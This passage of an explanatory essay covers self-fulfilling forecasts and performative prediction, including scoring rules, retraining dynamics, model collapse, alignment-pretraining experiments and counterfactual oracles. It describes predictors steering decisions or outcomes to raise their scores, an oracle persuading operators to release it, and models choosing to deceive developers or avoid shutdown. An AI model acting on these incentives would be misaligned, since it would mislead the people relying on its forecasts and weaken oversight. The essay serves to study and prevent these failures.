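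With more than two outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function whose slope stays within a given limit. With two outcomes, the predictor can misreport only by giving a probability that is too high or too low, but forecasts over three outcomes fill a triangle, so it can misreport in many more directions.

In the proof, the expected score of each honest forecast is the height of a surface above this triangle, so honest forecasts along a contour of the surface score equally. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function for which moving the forecast along a contour shifts the true probabilities toward higher points on the surface. The forecaster loses less expected score by misreporting than it gains by influencing the probabilities. A similar construction works against any proper rule.

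The proof guarantees only a small error, about 0.013 times the strength of the forecast's influence when that influence is weak. A rule for three outcomes might therefore perform much better than the common ones. But a document has far more than three possible versions, and nobody has shown how to build such a rule for text.

### The pull towards predictable outcomes

Even if the newspaper could print only accurate forecasts, some would have better expected scores than others. The expected score of an honest forecast is a convex function of its probabilities, so it curves upwards towards the extremes. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that an accurate forecast that is a mixture of other accurate forecasts never scores best among them. In the bank example, this rules out 60 per cent as the best-scoring forecast. With the logarithmic score, the accurate forecast that leaves the least uncertainty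 about the outcome always scores best.

This supports the earlier worry of Hubinger and colleagues that a predictor might favour a world that is easy to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* attributes to them the worst case, in which a predictor gains from human deaths because the dead are more predictable than the living.

For a predictor of documents, the pull would act on the whole text, not just the main event. If a 500-token article costs an average of 1 nat per token, its expected score is −500. Complete uncertainty about whether a run happens accounts for at most 0.69 nats of that loss. A score-maximising model might therefore gain far more from formulaic reporting than from making it certain whether the run happens. It might favour a month in which the newspaper reprints a standard press release or prints almost nothing.

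Stuart Armstrong, who researches AI systems that only answer questions, has argued that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. The condition $f(p) = p$ does not depend on how good or bad the outcome is. However terrible the consequences of the run, 90 per cent would remain an accurate forecast as long as depositors reacted in the same way.

The usual reply to these conclusions is that they assume a predictor that chooses its forecast for the score it will earn after people react. This is a good reply to the claims about exaggeration and the pull towards predictability. A model that only makes its forecast match its beliefs has no reason to print 97 per cent if it believes that doing so would make the true chance 94 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues describe such a model as playing a game against its own picture of the world. The forecast has to match the picture, but the picture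 changes with the forecast. The game settles only at a fixed point, where the two match, and which fixed point the model reaches depends on where it starts.

Armstrong's argument still holds despite the reply, because it requires only that the predictor release a fixed point. A model that isn't optimizing its score wouldn't search for the 90 per cent forecast, but it might still output it because of where its calculation happened to start.

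Whether real predictors will seek high scores by influencing what they predict depends on how developers build them. Selection during training could produce such a predictor, as in the population experiments of Krueger and colleagues. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that economic competition between models, or a move away from gradient-based training, could do so.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

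Another approach is to ask for forecasts that can't affect what they predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. As in the regulators' example, no single forecast can be accurate. A forecast of exactly 70 per cent, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care, earns the best score, and 90 per cent of these patients then die.

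The unit could instead ask for two *conditional forecasts*, one for each decision. If the forecast affects patients only through the unit's decision, holding that decision fixed removes the influence. The honest answers, 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it, lead the unit to provide the care.

However, the unit can score only the forecast for the decision it takes, because it never observes what would have happened otherwise. The predictor can therefore improve its score by swaying the decision. If its forecasts are honest, the unit provides extra care, which saves most of the patients, and the expected logarithmic score is −0.500. If it falsely forecasts that 95 per cent would die even with extra care, the unit withholds the care, and the accurate forecast that 90 per cent will die without it gets a better expected score of −0.325.

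*Joint Scoring Rules* takes this problem from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can solve it with a single predictor if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designers don't have to specify how much they value each one.

Two older remedies avoid the impossibility result, but each has a drawback. Chen and colleagues showed that a predictor will give honest forecasts for every action if the decision-maker sometimes takes each action at random. The intensive care unit would then have to withhold care from some patients purely to keep the forecasts honest. It could do so very rarely, but training would then need a huge amount of data. Oesterheld and Conitzer let the predictor choose the action and reward the predictor in proportion to how good the result is. The decision-maker must then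 measure this, and the predictor becomes a system that pursues outcomes.

### Making predictors compete

Rubi Hudson's proposal in *Joint Scoring Rules* is to use at least two predictors and score each against the others. If the decision-maker takes action $a$, and $s$ is an ordinary proper scoring rule, predictor $i$ receives

$$S_i = s(p_{i,a}, o) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i} s(p_{j,a}, o),$$

where $p_{i,a}$ is its forecast for that action, $o$ is the outcome and $n$ is the number of predictors. With two predictors, each one's score is the difference between its accuracy and its rival's. The scores always add up to zero. A more predictable outcome helps both predictors equally, so neither gains by steering the decision towards it.

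When forecasts disagree, the decision-maker in the main version of the scheme accepts the most favourable one for each action, then takes the action that looks best.

Suppose one of the hospital's two predictors gives a dishonest forecast that 95 per cent of patients would die even with extra care, while the other gives the honest forecast of 20 per cent. The unit believes the lower figure and provides the care. The dishonest forecast is then scored against the outcome, and its predictor loses by an expected 1.91 points. If both predictors give the dishonest forecast, the unit withholds care and both score zero. But an agreement to do this is unstable, because either predictor could switch to the honest forecast, which would lead the unit to provide the care, and win by an expected 1.91 points.

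The scheme also deals with predictors that make a bad action look good. If both predictors forecast that only 10 per cent would die without extra care, the unit withholds it. Either predictor could correct its forecast to 90 per cent without changing the decision, because the unit would still believe the other. The predictor that made the correction would then win once the outcomes were known.

Hudson proves that honesty by every predictor is an equilibrium under this scheme, meaning that no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. There can be other equilibria, but in all of them the decision-maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities, and every predictor is honest about that action. The theorem assumes that:

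- there are finitely many actions and outcomes;
- every predictor knows the true probabilities for every action;
- each predictor cares only about its own score and treats the others' forecasts as fixed;
- the decision-maker has consistent preferences and sticks to the announced rule.

A second theorem shows that a symmetric scoring rule can achieve this for all such preferences only if it is zero-sum in this way. Hudson concludes that honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by default, so developers would have to build in the competition.

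The decision-maker may find it hard to stick to the rule when predictors disagree, because it must ignore the less favourable forecast for each action. With two predictors, it can average their forecasts instead, provided its preferences satisfy a standard condition that expected-utility maximisers meet. With three or more, a single honest predictor may be unable to outweigh the others. An earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that averaging still works if groups of predictors can change their forecasts together, because all the others could then jointly exploit a predictor that lies.

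Under the main theorem, predictors have no positive reason to be honest about actions the decision-maker won't take, though a rival could exploit a very inaccurate forecast. If the decision-maker also wants reliable forecasts for those actions, it can choose at random among acceptable actions. Unlike Chen and colleagues' scheme, this never requires it to take a terrible action.

### Experiments and limits

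Hudson tested the scheme in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually took the actions that looked best given the forecasts. Training deliberately rewarded each model for the effect of its forecasts on the decision. This made the test harsher than ordinary training on past data, which has no such reward.

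Models trained on their own accuracy became the most accurate about the action the decision-maker took, because they steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, accuracy improved both for the action taken and across all eight, and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

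In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer the decision. Retraining them without the reward for influence worked about as well as keeping that reward and making each model compete against an identical frozen copy. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same model removed the steering faster and more completely. Hudson speculates that small disagreements help because they give the more accurate version an incentive to get its preferred action chosen. The results held when he changed the scoring rule, the decision rule and the number of competitors, but the experiments involved no language models or human decision-makers.

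The theorem assumes that each predictor treats its rival's forecast as fixed, which may not hold when the rival is a copy. Two copies of one model tend to answer alike, and Kundu and colleagues found that some language models change their strategy when they think the other player resembles them. A predictor that expects its copy to match whatever it says expects a score of zero for every forecast, so it has no incentive to manipulate the decision or to be honest. Hudson's experiments avoided this problem because training adjusted one forecast while holding the frozen copy's forecast fixed.

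Hudson also identifies a problem with actions that the decision-maker describes too loosely. If a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes, the predictor can still influence which dish they order. Describing the actions in more detail fixes this but can make the list very long. The decision-maker can search such a list by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining actions with the other, so a thousand actions take about ten comparisons. As a shortcut, a predictor can first forecast the final choice, and the decision-maker can then compare that action with all the rest at once.

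For the newspaper, the action is what it publishes. The predictors would estimate the chance of a run at 90 per cent if it publishes a "run" article, 20 per cent if it publishes a "calm" one and perhaps 5 per cent if it publishes nothing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, finding the best 100-token article would take about 1,560 comparisons if each comparison halved the set of candidates.

These conditional forecasts would have to stay private. Depositors who read them could react to them directly, and the newspaper's list of actions wouldn't account for that reaction. The published article would also no longer be a forecast in the ordinary sense, because the newspaper would have chosen it for its effect on the bank.

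## Which forecast does repeated retraining settle on?

A newspaper can fit its model to past data, release the forecasts, and refit the model once new data arrive, instead of training it to seek the best score. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes such retraining as the usual practical response when data change over time. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and prints the same forecast for each. After a month it counts the bank runs, some of which its forecast caused. It then retrains its model on the results and prints the new model's forecast.

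Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation. Let $\theta_t$ be the model's parameters in round $t$, let $D(\theta_t)$ be the distribution of data that results from deploying that model, and let $\ell$ be the loss. The next model is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

which is the best fit to the data that the previous model helped cause. A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model.

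When the forecast is a single probability $p$, the best fit to last month's outcomes under any strictly proper scoring rule is their true frequency, so retraining replaces $p$ with $f(p)$. The performatively stable forecasts are therefore exactly the fixed points of $f$, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

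$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution can shift when the parameters change by a given amount. When $\gamma$ is large, the loss rises steeply away from its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change with the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. For a single probability and squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the condition only requires the slope of $f$ to stay between −1 and 1, as in Banach's theorem.

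Hardt and Mendler-Dünner regard this as an algorithmic counterpart of the 1954 theorems. Unlike the forecaster in those theorems, a newspaper that keeps retraining needs only to observe what happens and doesn't have to know the response function.

If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never converge. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the event never happens after a forecast of one half or more and always happens after a lower one. With retraining, the forecast then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. In another, the loss is linear in the model's parameter, so the best fit always lies at one end of the permitted range. Even a tiny influence on the data can make the model jump from one end to the other in every round.

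Retraining can also fail to reach a fixed point even when one exists. In the earlier example, the chance of a run falls steadily from 80 to 20 per cent as the forecast rises from 49 to 51. A newspaper that starts at 49.9 moves to 53 and then alternates between 20 and 80. It never reaches the accurate forecast of 50.

Smaller steps solve this problem. If each new forecast weights the latest outcomes at 5 per cent and the previous forecast at 95 per cent, the newspaper's forecast settles at 50. *Repeated gradient descent*, which takes one small step per round instead of refitting the model completely, has a similar effect. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges too, although their proof requires the data to be less sensitive to the model. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, retrain on data kept from earlier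 rounds. They prove that this converges for a broader class of problems, and it also converged faster in their experiments.

The 2020 theorem doesn't cover language models, because their loss isn't convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem so that the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits the newspaper better, since depositors read the forecast, not the parameters. Whole documents are still difficult, because the number of observations that Perdomo and colleagues' finite-sample proof needs in each round grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data.

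### Two destinations in the bank-run example

The bank-run function fails the convergence condition because its slope reaches about 1.25. Retraining still settles on a forecast, but which one depends on where it starts.

| Rounds of retraining | Starting at 50% | Starting at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 65% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 82.7% |
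| 15 | 10.0% | 88.7% |

Repeated retraining settles on 10 per cent if the starting forecast is below 60 per cent, and on 90 per cent if it is above. The slope of $f$ at each fixed point explains why. Near 10 per cent the slope is 0.4, so each round reduces the forecast's distance from 10 to 0.4 of its previous size. Near 90 per cent the slope is 0.64, so the forecast converges more slowly. Near 60 per cent it is 1.225, so a small distance from 60 grows by more than a fifth in every round.

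The term "performatively stable" is confusing here because it also covers a forecast of exactly 60 per cent. Retraining would leave that forecast unchanged but would push nearby forecasts further from it. Smaller steps would only slow this drift.

The newspaper's first model is trained on data from years when nobody published forecasts. If 5 per cent of banks had runs in those years, the forecasts approach 10 per cent with repeated retraining. If the data cover a financial crisis in which 70 per cent of banks had runs, the forecasts approach 90 per cent. Depositors react to forecasts in the same way in both cases. Retraining does not involve comparing a future with few runs to one with many, so the original data can determine which forecast it settles on.

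Chance can also affect which forecast retraining settles on. Suppose the newspaper prints a 55 per cent chance of a run for each of 100 banks. The true chance is then 53.8 per cent, but about one time in ten, more than 60 of the banks will have runs. The retrained forecast will then be above the tipping point, and further rounds will probably move it towards 90 per cent. With 1,000 banks, this would almost never happen.

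Once the newspaper has settled on 90, it won't learn from new data that 10 would also have been accurate, because it sees runs at 90 per cent of the banks, as its model predicts. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that data gathered under a deterministic predictor can't in general identify what a different prediction would have caused, because each case comes with only one prediction. Randomising the forecasts would supply the missing evidence if the newspaper also recorded which forecast it printed for each bank. But some banks would then receive an alarming forecast purely as an experiment.

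The starting point matters less if readers see one sampled article. In the earlier example with one "run" and one "calm" article, each round of retraining replaces the probability $r$ that the model writes "run" with $0.2 + 0.7r$, so $r$ converges to two thirds from any starting point. If articles nearly always fulfil themselves, however, convergence can be too slow to matter. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, retraining takes about 346 rounds to halve the distance to the fixed point, so the starting point still largely determines the forecast for years.

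### Why accuracy alone leads to a fixed point

A newspaper that maximised its logarithmic score would not stop at 90 per cent. It would go on to about 97, because it also gains by moving the truth towards its forecast. Ordinary gradient training removes that gain, since it treats each observed outcome as given. It follows only the first term of the slope in the previous section:

$$\frac{f(p)-p}{p(1-p)}.$$

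For forecasts between 0 and 100 per cent, this is zero only at a fixed point.

Machine-learning software has an operation for this purpose called a *stop-gradient*, which passes a number through a calculation but treats its derivative as zero. In *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and co-authors apply it to the outcome probabilities, so training improves the forecast's fit to the outcomes without counting the forecast's influence on them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under a broad class of proper scoring rules, the resulting slope is zero only at fixed points. They also prove that small gradient steps converge to a nearby fixed point if $f$ is not too steep there.

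The result also applies to the predictor from the previous section that only matches its forecast to its beliefs. If $q$ is its belief about the chance of a run, a strictly proper scoring rule makes $p = q$ the best forecast, and the belief is correct only if $q = f(p)$. Both conditions hold only when $p = f(p)$, which means the forecast is a fixed point.

Treutlein and co-authors warn that such a predictor may still optimise outcomes as it searches for a fixed point, with bad consequences. Suppose that 5 per cent of banks would have runs without a forecast, but that publishing a forecast of $p$ changes the chance to $f(p) = 0.19 + 0.8p$. If a newspaper first forecasts 5 per cent, retraining moves its forecast to 23, then 37, then 49, and eventually to the only fixed point, 95 per cent. Bank runs go from rare to very likely, even though each retraining only fits the forecast to the latest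 outcomes.

Training has this stop-gradient if developers differentiate the score of each observed outcome and then average, as in ordinary training. The gradient then ignores the forecast's influence on the outcome. If they differentiate the average score instead, the gradient includes that influence, and the model moves towards the best-scoring forecast. Policy gradients, a common reinforcement learning method, do this. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a possible remedy called *decoupled approval*, which samples the action separately from the question used for feedback. For the newspaper, this could mean printing one draft and using the outcome to train the model only on another.

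They reach similar conclusions about learning algorithms that minimise *regret*, the shortfall in score against an imaginary rival forecaster. The rival knows the printed forecast and the response function but not the outcome, and both are scored on the outcomes that the printed forecast causes. The rival's best forecast is therefore $f(p)$. Under some technical conditions, average regret shrinks to zero exactly when the average error does. A newspaper that always prints 97.3 per cent has a better expected score than one that always prints 90, but it averages about 0.018 points of regret per forecast because the true chance is only 93.7 per cent. A newspaper that switches forever between 10 and 90 has no average regret. If the rival's forecasts had their own effects on depositors, low regret would instead require the best-scoring forecast.

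Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a simplified prediction market in which each trader submits one forecast and the market publishes an average weighted by the traders' capital. A trader with little capital can barely move the average, so its score depends far more on accuracy than on influence. They prove that equilibrium forecasts are close to a fixed point if every trader is small. For the bank-run function with the logarithmic score, a market of 100 equal traders has one equilibrium at about 90.3 per cent, when the true chance is 90.2 per cent. With ten traders, it is at about 92.4 per cent, when the true chance is 91.5 per cent. Another equilibrium is slightly below 10 per cent, so a market of small traders would give nearly accurate forecasts but could still settle on either outcome.

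### Training on the model's own text

The newspaper's forecasts are themselves text that a program may collect for training. Suppose a share $s$ of the next model's articles about the bank are old forecasts, and the rest are genuine reports of what happened. The next forecast is then

$$p_{t+1} = s\,p_t + (1-s)\,f(p_t).$$

When $s$ is below 1, this has the same fixed points as before, and the old forecasts only slow the model's movement towards 10 or 90. If $s$ is 1, the model learns only from its own old forecasts, so every forecast reproduces itself on average.

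In that extreme case, sampling errors determine how the model changes. Researchers call the resulting decline *model collapse*. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the basic arrangement, in which the first model learns from real data and each later model learns only from data its predecessor generated. Suppose each model writes 1,000 articles and the next one matches the share of articles on each topic. If one article in a thousand covers some rare event, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the next 1,000 will. If none does, no later model can learn about the event.

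Experiments have found similar losses. According to *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), Alemohammad and colleagues showed in 2023 that quality or diversity gradually declines when each generation of models receives too little fresh real data. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that rare cases in the original distribution disappear when models learn repeatedly from generated text.

Later work has made collapse look less inevitable. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that performance tended to collapse when each generation's output replaced the real data. Adding the output to the real data instead avoided collapse across a range of model sizes and architectures. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that for simple distributions, forgetting takes a long time if each generation has many samples. *Markovian Generation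 Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be weaker in realistic training.

The copying model shows why it helps to keep the old data. Suppose the true share of "run" articles is 10 per cent, and each generation again writes 1,000 articles. If each generation learns only from the one before, the tenth model's typical error is about 3 percentage points, and the error keeps growing. If each generation instead learns from an archive of the original data and all the articles written so far, the tenth model's typical error is about 1.2 points. It hardly grows after that, because each new batch is a smaller share of the archive.

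Model collapse is a fixed-point effect only in a degenerate sense. A model that learns only from its own text has many fixed points, and it drifts among them until it has lost too much variety to move any further. This can happen even if no reader believes the text. A steady supply of fresh text from a source the model doesn't influence gives the process a single fixed point at the true distribution.

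A newspaper could keep its forecasts away from 90 per cent by including older text in the training data, but the forecasts would be less accurate. If half the training data always came from years without published forecasts, when 5 per cent of banks had runs, retraining would settle at about 7 per cent whatever the starting forecast. Publishing that forecast would make the true chance of a run 9 per cent. Retraining would never correct this error, because depositors saw no forecast in the years that supply half the data.

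*Markovian Generation Chains* examines a different loop, in which a model repeatedly processes its own text without retraining. This is a Markov chain over texts, so a fixed point is a stationary distribution of texts. Such a loop doesn't necessarily reduce the variety of the sentences and can even increase it.

### Text about misaligned AI

Text can also influence a later model by describing how AI systems behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, the researchers made about 1 per cent of the training text synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which showed the systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

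They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
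|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence for the benign direction is much stronger. Documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by only 6 points, and only on questions similar to the documents. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but Tice and colleagues note that the resulting model probably knew little about what makes a misaligned action attractive.

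Some effects persisted after further training on example conversations and preferred answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on aligned examples chose misaligned actions 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on misaligned examples also chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model, which we would not expect if the examples were simply self-fulfilling. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in later training. They couldn't afford to repeat the training with different random seeds, and small models' choices between two options may be a poor guide to what a capable agent would do.

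*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also varied the amount of misaligned data in pretraining, but used small synthetic tasks instead of natural language. The results suggest that for harder tasks, later training on a narrow set of misaligned examples makes a model misbehave more widely only if the model saw misaligned examples early on. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that early exposure makes models easier to correct, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

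In a larger study of the general method, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that the method's effects were easy to override. They continued pretraining models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents describing an AI dispatcher that assigns ships to trade routes, either according to a charter of rules or for the highest profit. They then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. The largest model, trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, followed the charter in 90 per cent of cases where the two motives conflicted. When 164 of the examples instead favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13 per cent. This was not a replication of Tice's experiment, but it suggests that a small amount of contrary training can outweigh a much larger amount of descriptive text.

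Neither experiment demonstrates a fixed point. The documents were self-fulfilling, in that training on them made the behaviour they described more likely, but researchers wrote them to order, and the models' behaviour didn't affect the next model's training data. A complete loop would also require people to write about the model's behaviour and a later model to learn from what they wrote. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) suggests that this is already happening to some extent, since users describe their conversations with chatbots online and the default assistant character increasingly reflects such text. Neither experiment measured how strongly a change in a model's behaviour affects later writing about it, so they can't show whether the loop would amplify or damp a small change.

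Repeated retraining could also pass on an inaccurate description of a model. After training on the 164 contrary examples, Baines's model usually chose profit, but in conversation it still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Users who knew it only from conversation might write online that it follows rules, and the next model would learn from that description rather than from its predecessor's choices.

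## Can the system be asked about a world without its answer?

Retraining moves forecasts towards fixed points because the newspaper learns from outcomes that its own forecasts affected. The newspaper could instead ask how likely a bank run would be if nobody saw the forecast. That question has one right answer, regardless of how depositors would react to a published number. Getting a model to answer it is difficult because the newspaper intends to publish the answer.

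### Scoring only the answers that nobody sees

The best-known method is the counterfactual oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed it under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They imagined a system with unlimited intelligence that seeks only reward and knows an answer that would persuade people to release it from confinement. If its operators always shut it down before anyone read its answer, it would gain nothing by giving either the persuasive answer or a useful one.

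For the newspaper, their design would work like this:

1. The model gives its probability of a run next month.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the number. Suppose it does so one time in 50.
3. If the draw hides the number, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits a month, checks whether there was a run, and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise the model gets a reward of zero, the newspaper shuts it down, and only then does anyone read the number.

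Let $E$ be the event that the draw hides the forecast, and let $I_E$ be 1 if this happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for forecast $p$ and outcome $i$ is

$$R = I_E\,S(p,i).$$

Depositors can't react to a number that nobody publishes, so in hidden months the chance of a run is some fixed $b$, whatever the model forecasts. With the logarithmic score, the expected reward is

$$P(E)\,\big[\,b\log p + (1-b)\log(1-p)\,\big],$$

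which is highest when $p = b$. In the slope of the expected score, the term for influence disappears because $f'$ is zero in hidden months. If $b$ is 5 per cent, a forecast of 97.3 per cent, which earned the best score when depositors could read it, now has an expected score of −3.43 in a hidden month, against −0.20 for the honest forecast.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the same result with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Steering would require a path from the answer through the world to the reward. The arrow from the world to the reward is missing when people read the answer, and the arrow from the answer to the world is missing when they don't. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as two copies of the world, and only the copy where nobody reads the answer affects the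 reward.

Hidden months also provide cases where the model would have expected its forecast to affect the outcome but it didn't, which an archive of old articles lacks. Suppose a model accounts for its own influence and forecasts 10 per cent, which would be accurate if printed. In hidden months its expected score is −0.215, slightly worse than the honest forecast's −0.199, so training would slowly correct it.

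Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, argued that this also works with a plain sequence predictor in place of a reward-seeker. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the method as ordinary training on a stream of new cases, randomly selecting which ones to train on. The post originally claimed that self-confirming predictions can't happen if a secure program compares the hidden answer with what occurred, but its author later changed their mind.

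### What the method costs and assumes

Training only on hidden forecasts leaves little data, because 49 out of every 50 forecasts can't be used. To estimate a frequency near 30 per cent with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the newspaper needs about 84 outcomes. If it can use only hidden months, it has to make about 4,200 forecasts to get them. Armstrong and O'Rourke partly make up for this by asking many questions at once and scoring all the answers if the draw hides them.

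Hiding forecasts can also do harm. In the earlier example, regulators step in whenever a printed forecast reaches 50 per cent, which cuts the chance of a run from 80 to 20 per cent. If the newspaper covers 1,000 such banks a year and hides the forecasts for 20 of them, about 16 of those 20 will have runs, compared with about four if the forecasts were printed. The method therefore causes about 12 extra bank runs a year, and hiding more forecasts to speed up training would cause more.

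*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that doesn't withhold real answers. The system plans using a world model in which its answer is always erased, although people in the real world always read it. This requires a world model that designers can edit, which a language model doesn't come with.

The original design also limits what people can ask, because a program must be able to check the answer without human help. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The quality of the answers people read depends on how well the unread answers are scored, so doctors would have to test the treatment even when the draw hid the forecast.

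The method also assumes that the model cannot influence or foresee the draw. Logarithmic scores are never above zero, so a reward-seeking model would prefer a visible month, which guarantees a reward of zero, and would avoid hidden months if it could. The other assumptions are that the model cannot corrupt the scoring program and that it cares only about the reward for the current answer, not about making later questions easier.

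Finally, the newspaper must not replace a hidden forecast with another one. When the draw hides the forecast, an editor who wants to know about the bank will be tempted to ask again. Suppose that $b$ is 30 per cent and that a second copy of the model answers 30, which the newspaper prints. Under the bank-run function, the true chance falls to 24.6 per cent, and the scoring program uses the resulting outcome to train the first copy. A clever first copy might anticipate this and stop forecasting what would happen if no one heard a forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. Rubi and Johannes doubt that people would comply, and warn that rephrased or related questions can leak the same information. The newspaper could suspend all its forecasts about the bank until the hidden month is over, but its readers would then lose even more forecasts.

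### Telling a text predictor that nobody will read it

A newspaper that uses a pretrained language model might skip the special training and instead describe, in the prompt, a world in which nobody hears the model's answer. Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to do this.

The first is to condition on a world in which people ignore the model's output. They think this goes a fair way towards making a predictor ignore its own influence, but people rarely pay for a powerful predictor and then don't use it. If the prompt implies that they did, one explanation the model could infer is that a hostile AI has already taken control. The model would then predict the text that such an AI would produce, and people in the real world would read it.

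Some made-up numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose the model initially gives a hostile takeover a probability of 0.1 per cent. It thinks people would ignore its output 1 per cent of the time in a normal world, and always after a takeover. Once it learns that they ignored the output, the probability of a takeover is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999\times 0.01} \approx 9\%.$$

The model has become about 90 times as suspicious, although the newspaper wanted only a routine forecast about a bank.

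A random number generator can provide an innocent explanation for a hidden forecast. The newspaper publicly commits to hiding the forecast if a quantum device produces a particular number, and the prompt includes both the commitment and the fact that the number came up. If a hostile AI can't influence the device, that number is equally likely with or without a takeover, so the probability of a takeover stays at 0.1 per cent.

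This works only if the model treats the draw as random. A prompt can state that it was, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that no observation can guarantee it, since an intruder might have tampered with the device or fooled the people who installed it. If the model assumes that a hostile AI would always force a hidden draw, and the chance without tampering is one in 50, the probability of a takeover rises to about 5 per cent, which is lower than 9 per cent but still far above its starting value.

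They also worry that people in the predicted world may behave oddly if they see evidence that they live in a simulation. An outcome that is very unlikely in reality but certain in a simulation would be such evidence, and an accurate prediction would include the odd behaviour. The evidence is weak if the newspaper hides forecasts one time in 50, but it would be strong if the newspaper hid them only one time in a million.

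A hypothetical can also contradict what the model has learned. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends asking questions as though the answer were deleted immediately, and notes that the question needn't describe the real world as long as it is consistent. But if the hypothetical is impossible given the training data, the conditional probability is undefined, and any number could count as correct. A newspaper that has announced it publishes every forecast would come close to this problem if it asked about a month in which it left a forecast unpublished.

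### Predicting only the past

A forecast can't change something that has already happened. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider asking only about times before the model existed. The newspaper might ask for a bank report from the months between the end of the training data and the model's completion. The model has no record of those months, so it would have to predict what happened, and depositors could react to the report only after those months had passed.

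This is safer but much less useful, because the newspaper wants to know about next month. It could learn how banks in similar trouble fared when it did not yet publish forecasts, but it would have to judge for itself whether the comparison still holds.

The alternative is to ask about a past that never happened. A user might write that a large lender failed in 2019 and ask for the articles that followed. This allows a far wider range of questions, but a model trained on the real news from 2019 will have learned that the lender survived. It could treat the prompt as a request for counterfactual history, as a novel, or as a forgery. Hubinger and colleagues call this approach very promising if models generalise well, but nothing in the training text specifies which reading a model should choose.

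Even the plain version leaves one clue about the future. A model may be able to infer its size and how much data it learned from, which would imply that the world went on to build it. It might then treat its existence as fixed and predict only histories that lead there. It might also be uncertain when it was completed and predict a world in which people are already reading its forecasts. It could then produce a forecast that would fulfil itself in that imagined world. Hubinger and colleagues think this may be tolerable, because the same text might have no such effect in ours. They are more concerned about forecasts that would fulfil themselves in many different worlds.

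The method also works only if the model doesn't answer as though it were in the past. A model that answers as though it were 2023 and readers were waiting for its report has the same reasons to account for its influence as a model forecasting next month.

### Other predictors bring the influence back

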